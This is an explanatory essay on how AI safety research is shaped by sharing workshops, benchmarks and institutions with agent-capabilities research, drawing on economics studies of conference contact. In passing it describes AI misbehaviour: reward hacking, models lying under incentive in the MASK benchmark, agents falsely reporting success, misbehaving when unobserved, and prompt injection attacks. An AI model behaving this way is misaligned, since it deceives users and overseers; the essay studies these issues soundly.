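# How AI safety research changes when it shares venues with agent-capabilities research

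## Safety research, capabilities research and the places where they meet

AI research has two broad aims, and the same people often work on both, using the same models. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. For example, a team might train a shopping assistant on more recordings of people using websites so that it completes more orders. Safety research is meant to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Another team might build a monitor that stops the assistant from obeying instructions hidden in a malicious web page. Alignment research is the part of safety research meant to make a system pursue what people intend, for instance by training the assistant to admit that an order failed instead of inventing a receipt.

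Safety research began largely as philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into five problems that engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits the field to technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

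Much of the contact between safety and capabilities researchers now concerns agents. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. One example is a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests. Casper and colleagues add that agents do this with little or no human oversight, which is why safety researchers care about them in particular.

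### Where the two kinds of research meet

A shared venue is any place, physical or not, where both kinds of research meet. Workshops are the most visible example. The Montreal research consortium IVADO held its *1st Workshop*, a four-day meeting on the capabilities and safety of agents, in October 2025. The programme listed a talk called "The Path to Superhuman Computer Use" one day before Yoshua Bengio's talk on avoiding catastrophic risks from uncontrolled AI agency. The organisers hoped for "cross-pollination between communities" and a shared research agenda.

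A benchmark, meaning a standard set of scored tasks, is also a venue, because safety and capabilities researchers both aim their work at it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was meant to support experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) nonetheless classed it as a capabilities benchmark in *Safetywashing*.

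Safety and capabilities researchers at the same company can be in contact for years. OpenAI, for example, employed alignment researchers alongside the people who built ChatGPT. Academic institutes are similar. Mila, in Montreal, is home to both Bengio and Aishwarya Agrawal, who spoke at the IVADO workshop about agents that solve complex reasoning tasks. A literature can also be a venue for people who never meet. People who want to control models and people who want to sell them both read papers on learning from human feedback.

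### Three outcomes

Contact of this kind could change safety research for better or worse, or hardly at all. Three outcomes recur in the arguments about it.

Safety-washing means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, intentionally or not. Ren, Basart and colleagues point out that when a safety score rises with general ability, a developer can train a larger model and report the higher score as safety progress. To show that a result was safety-washed, one needs evidence that somebody offered it as safety progress and a measurement showing that ordinary growth in capability would have produced about the same result.

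Acceleration is capability progress that arrives earlier than it would have without the safety work in question. It reduces the time available for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, faster development leaves a shorter period with systems at each level of capability, so researchers learn less about making one level safe before the next arrives. It is fairly easy to show that developers used a safety technique to build a stronger product. It is much harder to show that nobody else would have found the technique at about the same time, which is also necessary to establish that the safety work caused meaningful acceleration.

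Grounding means that safety research is better tested because researchers do it on real, capable systems. Good evidence of it would be a safety method that looked sound on a toy problem, failed on a working agent, and was then revised into a form that worked. A rise in the number of safety papers about agents does not establish grounding, since those papers could be worse than the ones they replaced. Even critics of contact with mainstream machine learning acknowledge some of this benefit. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo judged that alignment researchers had given the field too much attention, but he granted that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise.

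A single piece of work can have all of these effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. It provided grounding by letting alignment researchers try out ideas about human supervision on real language models. It also made the models better at carrying out tasks, which was acceleration if it led to useful products sooner. A company that reported the whole improvement as progress on safety would be safety-washing.

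### Drawing the line

All of this assumes that one can tell safety work from capabilities work, and researchers disagree about how. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a well-known proposal. It starts from the observation that a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if it is misused or its developers lose control of it. A better score on a safety metric is therefore weak evidence of progress on safety if general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, improved too.

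Suppose a researcher starts with model A. Model B scores higher on safety and the same on general capability, while model C scores higher on both. B is clearly safer than A, but it is unclear whether C is, because its extra capability could help or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unplanned rise in capability a capabilities externality. They ask researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and its effect on standard measures of general capability, and to claim a safety contribution only if the balance between safety and capability has improved.

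Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary image models that recognise images more accurately also detect anomalies better. A method that improves detection only by raising accuracy therefore makes the model no safer than it would have become by default. A method meets their standard if it raises detection above the usual level for a given accuracy, and they found that such methods exist.

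One objection is that some safety problems only appear in more capable systems, so somebody has to build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build these systems anyway, that safety researchers can then use them, and that many neglected problems can be studied now. This reply is strong when outsiders have access to capable models, but weaker when companies restrict access to the best ones, which gives safety researchers a reason to join those companies.

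The US National Science Foundation and two private partners made a similar distinction in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million funding programme. It excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of improving standard metrics such as accuracy. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as a central part of safety research. So people who agree that capability gains should not count as safety can still disagree about what should.

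In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) doubts that research can be labelled "alignment" or "capabilities". On Ngo's account, these are primarily properties of AI systems. A model can be capable and badly aligned, but the terms are harder to apply to research, partly because good research tends to have unforeseen uses. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps people inspect the model and may also help them get more capable behaviour from it. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is very hard will find most existing work useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task in a way that will not generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research and puts it in neither category.

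Ngo instead sorts research by approach, along two axes. The first runs from the average case to the worst case. Most machine-learning research improves typical performance, while alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and occur mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice. The second runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of the internal workings that produce it. Ngo favours work on internals because nobody can reliably infer a system's motives from its behaviour. The table gives Ngo's central examples.

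| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | Robustness to adversaries |
| Science of behaviour | Study of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a misbehaving system can do) |
| Science of internals | Interpretability based on human concepts | Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's parts) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) |

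In this scheme, work near the bottom right is alignment research and work near the top left is capabilities research. Ngo concedes that where each field is placed is subjective. A bigger difficulty is that even work near the bottom right can be dual-use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for agent foundations, kept some of that work secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. A reply under Ngo's post proposed replacing the average-case to worst-case axis with one for whether a method can fail and be improved after each failure, or has to work without a single failure. The reply also added new axes, such as whether the research helps explain the people an AI system serves as well as the system itself. One clear use of the scheme in studying shared venues is to detect when a researcher drifts from worst-case questions to average-case ones, or from internals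 to behaviour, while still labelling every paper "safety".

Early evidence suggests that a lot of work labelled alignment research relies on the same kinds of evidence as ordinary machine learning. Navaie (2026) makes a similar distinction between the two fields in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, where mainstream AI research shows what a system can do on average, whereas alignment research must show that dangerous behaviour is absent even in the worst case. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and a single coder, the first figure could easily be far off (the 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%).

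Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, goes further and argues that no technical line separates research that helps humanity from research that harms it. For example, an obedient model will help build a dangerous one if someone asks it to, and tools for understanding models help developers build faster. Critch thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies put any method for making a system do what people want straight into their products and their own programming tools. Getting powerful AI earlier isn't always worse, because if it arrived late, when a lot of computing power was sitting idle, its abilities might jump more suddenly.

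How much this matters depends on which danger one has in mind. Someone who thinks the hard part is getting an AI system to do what anyone at all intends can still count obedience as progress, even if it speeds up AI development somewhat, while someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient systems cannot. But if Critch is right that the value of a technical idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it, shared venues matter directly because they help determine who receives it.

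### Truthfulness, taken apart

Truthfulness is a practical example of the distinction between safety and capabilities research. Almost everyone wants truthful AI, and it sounds like a safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model that answers questions about medicines is accurate if its beliefs about them are correct. It is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is honest if it says what it believes, even when a user would prefer to hear something else.

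Accuracy is a capability, since knowing more correct facts is much of what people mean by a better model. It also largely determines scores on some tests that aren't labelled as accuracy tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models statistically and found that scores on TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, mostly track general capability.

The evidence on honesty points the other way. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide, then asked them neutral questions about the same fact to establish what they believed. A statement that contradicted the model's own belief counted as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87, where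 1 would be a perfect match), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The scoring does not count evasive answers as lies, so a model can look honest by evading the question. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who were among those who proposed the split, also helped build this test, which supports it.

A later test by other researchers roughly fits this pattern. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) evaluated models for use by the Dutch government. GPT-5 scored highest on factuality, at 0.76, but lowest on honesty, at 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o. Across all the models tested, however, the two scores had a slight positive correlation.

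Calibration is harder to place, partly because a team could report either calibration error or the Brier score as its measure. Suppose two models answer two-option questions. One is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and the other is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second (lower is better), because it also rewards accuracy. In real language models, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a plain measure of calibration error.

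Training results suggest that calibration can improve without much help from general capability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with about four billion parameters, tiny by current standards, can match frontier models on calibration with far less compute than matching them on accuracy would take. The paper still calls controlling false answers a "distinct capability", so the term doesn't distinguish safety research from capabilities research here.

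A model can also have a low rate of false answers because it often declines to answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scored willingness to decline separately from calibration. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than any other model, but its calibration was unremarkable, so its low hallucination rate may reflect reticence more than good judgement about its own limits.

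Accuracy is a capability, honesty looks largely separate from it, and calibration is separate if measured properly. These distinctions show which claims of truthfulness are at risk of safety-washing, but not whether work on truthfulness accelerates AI. A well-calibrated agent is easier to sell and to leave unattended, and Casper and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because an uncontrollable system is of little use for automated research. Work on honesty or calibration could therefore speed up the use of AI without changing any capability benchmark score, and the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would not detect this.

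### Why a change of agenda is hard to attribute

If a safety researcher who used to study small models attends a workshop on agents and a year later writes mostly about agents, the workshop may have played no part in the change.

Researchers choose which venues to attend. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, gives researchers in each camp reasons to approach the other. It tells capabilities researchers that alignment is underexplored and can help launch products, and alignment researchers that they need to understand the newest models and can gain influence by working on them. Anyone persuaded by such reasons was already changing direction before attending a shared event. Also, if a funder encourages contact with mainstream machine learning, as Ngo recalls Open Philanthropy doing, its grantees may attend more mixed events and write different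 papers without either change causing the other.

Developments in agents also affect the whole field at the same time. Casper and colleagues revised a year-old research agenda, in part because companies had begun deploying far more agents, and added a companion report on managing the risks. Researchers who attended no mixed workshop read the same news and used the same products. The workshops also result partly from these developments. The proposal for ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* justifies another edition by citing new agents, the risks they bring and the 235 submissions to the first.

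A field-wide trend can make a workshop look more influential than it was. Suppose agents featured in 10% of attendees' papers before a workshop and 40% after it, while the share among comparable researchers who stayed away rose from 10% to 30%. The field-wide trend then accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The workshop accounts for at most the remaining 10, and some of those are due to the attendees' prior interest. Before-and-after counts of papers and researchers' own accounts of what changed their minds lack this comparison group. Much better evidence comes from cases where chance, or an administrator acting for unrelated reasons, decided who would meet whom, and most of those cases come from other sciences.

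## What meeting in person does to scientific collaboration

Economists have studied in-person meetings between researchers in medicine, political science and the natural sciences. Their studies are good evidence that meeting in person leads researchers to work together, and weaker evidence that it changes what they work on. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly assigned AI safety researchers to meet capabilities researchers.

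### The cost of finding a partner

Much of this research is about the time and effort it takes to find a collaborator. Suppose a safety researcher wants to test a monitor on a realistic agent and needs help from someone who builds agents. Published papers show who has the skills, but they rarely show who has time this spring, what that person plans to do next, or whether the two would get on. A short conversation can answer all of this. Once people have found each other, they still have to arrange meetings, explain complicated ideas and check each other's work. Working in the same place makes it easier both to find a collaborator and to work together, so the fact that neighbours collaborate more doesn't show which effect matters.

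*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of search costs, which was attached to a Harvard Medical School competition for $50,000 grants to find new clinical uses for medical imaging. Researchers who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, who spent 90 minutes viewing and discussing one another's posters.

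Pairs from the same room were about 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. Joint applications were rare in both groups, at 0.28% of same-room pairs and 0.16% of the others. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway, so the result depends on around eight pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

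People in the same clinical area benefited most. Of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, 11 shared a clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. This is a bit surprising, because specialists in the same area would probably know of each other already. Perhaps they had read each other's papers but didn't know what the other person planned to work on next. Boudreau and colleagues also suggest that a shared background made it easier to turn a conversation into a project.

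### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

Ordinary conferences are harder to study because people choose whether to go. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied participants in the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of scientific meetings. Attendees became more likely to start working with each other, and to continue if they already had. Junior researchers, people based near the venue and people with earlier ties to the conference benefited most. But the study's statistical adjustments may not fully correct for who chose to attend.

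The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The academics due to attend had no choice about missing it, and the programme, which was already public, showed who they were. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) assembled data on 17,467 academics from the programmes of the 2009 to 2012 APSA meetings and of the Midwest Political Science Association meeting, a very similar conference that went ahead every year.

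Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose that 18% of the people at conference A normally go on to write a paper with another participant, and that this falls to 14% in the year a storm cancels the conference. At conference B, which goes ahead as usual, the share falls from 15% to 14%. A's share fell by four percentage points and B's by one, so the estimated effect of the cancellation is three points. The two conferences can start at different levels, but the estimate is only right if their shares would have changed by the same amount without the storm. If A's most sociable regulars would have stayed away that year for an unrelated reason, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of their absence.

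Something like this could have happened in 2012. Before the New Orleans meeting, 1,109 academics signed a petition to boycott it because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages. Campos and colleagues found that only 30 of them had registered for the meeting, and that signatories did not differ noticeably from other participants or switch to the Midwest meeting.

The cancellation made participants about 16% less likely to write a paper later with someone else on the programme, a drop of 2.4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between individuals, or 1.6 points in a simple comparison of averages. The losses were mainly in collaborations between institutions, with no clear effect on colleagues at the same institution, who could meet anyway. The chance of working with someone from the same broad conference theme roughly halved, although this result was weaker among people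 who had almost certainly planned to attend. Being assigned to the same session made no detectable difference. The conference seems to have connected people who had related interests but worked in different places.

Participants did not publish detectably less overall. They may have written with other people instead, though the evidence for this was not statistically clear. This matters for mixed AI events because a safety researcher who finds a capabilities co-author at a workshop may drop a project with another safety researcher. Counting the new papers would then overstate what the workshop added.

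Conferences also spread ideas among people who never become co-authors. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) is a companion study of the same cancellation, covering 29,142 papers. It estimates that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

### Years in the same building

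Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris allowed a test of much longer contact. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency began clearing the campus in 1997 and moved laboratories around it for 17 years. The laboratories often had little notice and little say in where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, combined records of the moves with 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. In that period, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building and 248 pairs that had shared one were separated.

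Laboratories that came to share a building were 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Such collaboration was rare to begin with (about 0.4% of pairs each year), and the increase appeared only two or more years after the move. The moves weren't truly random, so laboratories with influence could have arranged to be near partners they already wanted. If they had, collaboration should have started rising before the move, but Catalini found no such rise.

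Catalini found no significant drop in collaboration when laboratories were moved apart. If the daily convenience of being neighbours decided who worked together, collaboration should have fallen about as much as it had risen when laboratories were brought together. Sharing a building also mostly helped laboratories that worked on different topics. Those with similar topics, which had probably already met at conferences, showed no clear gain. Both results suggest that the main obstacle was finding a partner, rather than working together from a distance. In *Proximity*, Clancy reviews this study alongside work on patents and mathematics papers and similarly concludes that being close matters more for meeting people than for continuing to work with them.

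Across the campus as a whole, however, laboratories collaborated less with each other after the moves. They worked more with their new neighbours, but this did not make up for the collaboration they lost with laboratories elsewhere on campus. Catalini suggests that the new neighbours were worse matches than those the laboratories would have chosen. Putting two groups in one building can therefore increase contact between them while reducing each group's contact with everyone else.

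### Changes of topic

None of this shows that contact changes a research agenda. Catalini quotes the example of the economist Robert Solow, who expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics. His office was near Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards mainstream economics.

Catalini looked for the same thing at Jussieu by measuring how much two laboratories' reference lists overlapped. The measure excluded their joint papers, which would have made the lists look alike automatically. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, laboratories were about 20% more similar in what they cited. They also became more likely to publish in journals that were new to them but familiar to the laboratory next door. When neighbouring laboratories were separated, their citations became less similar, even though their joint research did not significantly decline. This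 suggests that collaboration can survive at a distance, but that a broader influence on what people read needs continued contact.

The Harvard experiment suggests that even one evening can have an effect. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed 306 of the participants, who had worn badges that recorded who talked face to face, through six years of publications. Imaging journals, which matched the event's subject, made up 21% of the journals in which same-room pairs published, compared with 6% for other pairs. The numbers are small (48 different journals for same-room pairs and 169 for the rest), but all the participants came because they were interested in imaging and heard the same introduction, so general enthusiasm for imaging can't easily explain the gap.

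Lane and colleagues suggest that conferences focus people's attention on the conference's topic. If that also holds for AI, the topic of a workshop that mixes safety and capabilities researchers could matter as much as who attends. Both groups would do more work on agents after a workshop on agents, and more on detecting deception after a workshop on that.

The effect of talking also depended on how similar two people's interests already were. Lane and colleagues used the standard subject keywords of medical databases to measure what share of a pair's later keywords one member had picked up from the other's earlier work. Talking raised this share from about 4.1% to 7.7% among people with moderately similar interests, but hardly changed it among people with very similar interests.

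Joint papers followed a similar pattern. Talking led to an estimated 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical fields partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same field. The first estimate is shaky, since only about 2% of pairs had partly overlapping fields and the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Same-field pairs who talked also cited each other about three fewer times, which Lane and colleagues interpret as a sign of competition. Sharing a field thus made it easier to put together a grant application in a few weeks, but it did not lead to the most productive partnerships over six years.

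Many safety and capabilities researchers probably have this moderate overlap. They train the same kinds of models with the same tools but want to learn different things from them. This evidence suggests they are good candidates for influencing each other, but only if a clinical specialty is a reasonable stand-in for a research camp, which is far from certain.

### Better papers and worse ones

Contact might also change the quality of research. Catalini's theory predicts more papers at both extremes of quality. When working together is easy, researchers will try weak ideas they would otherwise have dropped and put more effort into promising ones. Among laboratories that collaborated, becoming neighbours made a paper in the most-cited quarter 1.36 times as likely, while papers in the next quarter became rarer. Papers in the least-cited quarter became slightly more common, but that could easily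 be chance, and nobody can count the failed projects that never led to a paper. The gains in highly cited work came mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics.

Other studies partly support this. Campos and colleagues found that when two people from the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), Catalini and two co-authors report that lower travel costs led chemists to take on more novel and higher-quality projects, including ones that combined knowledge from different sub-fields. In the Harvard experiment, however, reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

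Citations and journal rankings are poor measures of what safety researchers care about, because a paper that makes agents much more capable may collect thousands of citations. If mixed teams produced more highly cited work, this could mean that their safety research was better grounded, that they sped up capabilities research, or both.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Meeting in person may have smaller effects in AI because researchers there already share preprints and argue in online forums, but easy access to papers doesn't seem to replace knowing the people who write them. The Harvard participants could search an online database of their colleagues' publications, and after the events the organisers sent everyone a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People who had shared a room still applied together more often. Clancy also describes a study of citations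 between mathematicians, which found that from the early 2000s onwards, distance no longer affected who cited whom once personal ties were accounted for. Those ties still mattered, especially between people in different fields.

The objection is stronger for people who already read the same work, since Jussieu laboratories with similar topics gained little from becoming neighbours. A mixed workshop would then help a theorist who rarely reads about agents more than a safety researcher who tests them every week.

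The conditions at Harvard were also unusually favourable. Every application needed at least two people and was due within weeks, so participants had a financial reason to find a partner quickly. Most AI workshops offer neither funding nor a deadline. A shared office is more like Jussieu, where the effects were larger but took years to appear.

A more serious gap is that these studies mostly measure who works with whom and provide little evidence about whose research questions the collaborators adopt. Catalini's measure of overlap in references goes up by the same amount whether laboratory A starts reading what B reads or the reverse. Lane and colleagues added together the keywords that moved in each direction. Measures like these would not distinguish a safety researcher who gives up worst-case questions to improve an agent's average score from a capabilities researcher who starts to worry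 about worst cases.

A better study would not be difficult to run. The organisers of a mixed workshop could assign participants to discussion groups at random and follow their papers for a few years. They could count separately how often safety researchers took up topics from the capabilities researchers in their group and how often the reverse happened. Someone would still have to read the papers to see whether the new topics had improved the safety research.

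## Workshops on AI agents that take both kinds of paper

A workshop at a machine-learning conference is usually a one-day event with invited talks, posters and a panel discussion. The field's three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each host dozens. Bellamy (2026) counted 4,943 workshop papers at ICML 2026, compared with 5,872 in the main programme, in *icml 2026*, a data set collected mostly from the conference's website. Many of that year's workshops were about agents, and several took papers on making agents safer as well as papers on making them more capable.

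### How a workshop gets its agenda

Organisers send a proposal to the conference's workshop chairs. For ICML 2026, the two chairs read 247 proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier, and accepted 44. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, explain that they first rejected any proposal with a clear shortcoming, such as an unrealistic schedule or more than a few unconfirmed speakers. They then compared the remaining proposals, about 70, with others on similar topics and made the final choice partly on personal taste.

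Organisers have to choose most of their speakers before they issue the call for papers, which lists the topics they welcome, and so before they know what papers will arrive. An organiser who recruits four speakers who build agents and four who attack them has already decided much of what the audience will hear.

These workshops review papers quickly. The organisers of the first Workshop on Agents in the Wild (2026) advertised for reviewers who knew the topics, with or without reviewing experience, and planned to announce decisions 24 days after the deadline. The second edition allowed 14 days. Reviewers have enough time to judge whether a paper fits the workshop and whether its experiments look sensible, but probably too little to find out whether a safety gain came from a more capable model, since this often takes new experiments.

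Corporate sponsorship looks like a weak influence on these workshops. Both calls for Agents in the Wild listed the sponsors as still to be decided. FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), another ICML workshop, had three sponsors, including the mattress company Eight Sleep. Companies have more influence when their staff organise the event or give the talks.

Most of these workshops are also non-archival, meaning they do not formally publish the papers they accept, so authors can submit the same paper to a main conference or another workshop. For example, four ICLR workshops in the same year accepted a paper on GLEAN, a method for verifying agents' work in high-stakes settings (van der Schaar Lab, 2026). One was Agents in the Wild. Another was VerifAI-2, whose special theme, according to ICLR's programme, was building verifiable tasks and environments for reinforcement learning, in which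 a model learns by trial and error. Developers use such environments to train more capable models. The same paper could thus reach both people worried about unsafe agents and people looking for better training methods.

The organisers of AI Discovery in the Wild (2026), a workshop on agents that search for discoveries in science and engineering, went further and encouraged authors to submit the drafts they were about to send to NeurIPS. The rule may be popular partly out of habit, since a workshop on foundation models at ICLR (2025) used nearly the same wording as Agents in the Wild did a year later.

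The rule helps ideas spread, but it makes accepted papers poor evidence that a workshop changed anyone's research. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If a new workshop accepts 100 papers on prompt injection that researchers had already written for a main conference, the workshop didn't cause any of that work.

### The Agents in the Wild series

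*Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* is a clear example of a workshop that takes both safety and capabilities papers. It met at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 and at ICML in Seoul that July. The third edition is due at NeurIPS in Sydney. Another workshop there, on conversational agents, is scheduled for 11 or 12 December (RTCA Workshop, 2026).

The organisers mainly argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. In *Agents in the Wild*, Song, Wang and colleagues point out that agents act on their own and can make irreversible decisions. For the second edition, the organisers told ICML that the problem had become more urgent, partly because agents such as OpenClaw now took part in online communities made up only of agents. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, existing safeguards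 were also not designed for systems this autonomous.

All three workshops aim, in their descriptions, to bring together different disciplines, and their calls for papers also mention academia and industry. Safety and capabilities researchers mix through the choice of topics and speakers. Neither the descriptions nor the calls present them as two groups that ought to meet, whereas the IVADO organisers hoped for cross-pollination between them.

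Both calls for papers list the same twelve topics. Six are mainly about safety: alignment, security and privacy, hallucination, interpretability, fairness, and ethics and governance. Three are mainly about building or running agents, including agent infrastructure and post-training (further training after a model's initial training). The other three could be either: evaluation, coordination between agents, and interdisciplinary work. A paper on a faster way to train web-browsing agents would fit one of the topics even if it didn't mention any harm, although the call opens with the question of how agents can act "safely and securely".

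Companies were more involved in the second Workshop on Agents in the Wild (2026) than in the first. All eight organisers of the first edition listed only university affiliations, at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz and Virginia Tech. On the second edition's website, three of the eight organisers listed a company: Meta Superintelligence Labs, Amazon, or Virtue AI, which sells security for AI systems.

The speakers came from a wider range of organizations. Five of the eight listed for the first edition had a company affiliation, and most of those five also held a university post. The companies included Google DeepMind, Amazon and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations. Two others came from nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk: LawZero, which Bengio founded, and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

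Going by their titles, two of the invited talks were about capabilities. *Frontiers of Agentic AI* (Wang, 2026) surveyed the area, and *ARLArena* (Sun, 2026) presented a framework for training agents with reinforcement learning. *From LLMs to Agents* (Liu, 2026) covered evaluation, which both safety and capabilities researchers need. A fourth talk was about security. Sun and Liu also joined two security researchers on a panel, *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026). Such contact could change what someone works on, but we can't tell from a programme whether it did.

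Even the organisers had little evidence about the workshop's effects when they proposed a second edition. ICML accepted it on 1 April, 25 days before the first took place. The "success" they cited was 235 submissions and an expected audience of 800. These numbers show that many people wanted to present work on agents, but they don't measure whether the workshop led to better safety research.

### Earlier workshops

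Song and colleagues described the first edition as the "first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild, which is true only under a narrow definition of the subject. ICML hosted a workshop on reliable machine learning in the wild in 2016, when few systems could act as agents in the current sense, and NeurIPS hosted one on machine-learning safety in 2022.

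A year later, agents were already the main subject. In *Multi-Agent Security*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues presented security as the key to AI safety. One group of presenters included John Yang, Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who also helped build SWE-bench, which capabilities researchers widely use to test whether models can fix real software bugs. In 2024 Narasimhan helped organise another NeurIPS workshop, which Pan, Lee and colleagues described in *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*. Pan, who was known for research on reward hacking and on agents that behave unethically in text games, was also an organiser, so safety and capabilities researchers ran the workshop together. Dawn Song, another organiser, later helped found Agents in the Wild.

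Mixed workshops on agents have therefore existed for at least three years, and some of the same people have run them throughout. The number of people who want to hold one has changed more. Neu and Paquette counted 60 ICML workshop proposals in 2026 with some variation of "agentic AI" in the title.

### A sample of accepted papers

A call for papers shows only what organisers will consider, so the table below sorts 18 accepted papers from six agent workshops held in 2026. A paper counts as safety if its title or abstract presents it mainly as a way to find, measure or reduce harm or misbehaviour. It counts as capabilities if it is mainly about improving or measuring agents' performance, and as both if it gives the two aims similar weight.

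Authors or their employers announced the three papers from Agents in the Wild, which are Salesforce (2026)'s work on failures of agent identity, GLEAN, and a paper on subliminal signals in preference labels, the judgements that developers use to train models. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites the one paper from Failure Modes in Agentic AI, a study of agents that wrongly report success. The others were oral presentations, which organisers usually reserve for papers they think are especially good. They are the first eight of sixteen in the Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026), all three in AI Agents for Discovery in the Wild's *Accepted Papers* (2026), two from a workshop on self-improving AI in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), and the first in the SCALE Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2026).

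| Workshop | Papers | Safety | Capabilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the Wild (ICLR) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure Modes in Agentic AI (ICML) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SCALE (ICML) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI (ICLR) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| AI with Recursive Self-Improvement (ICLR) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI Agents for Discovery in the Wild (CAIS) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
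| Total | 18 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

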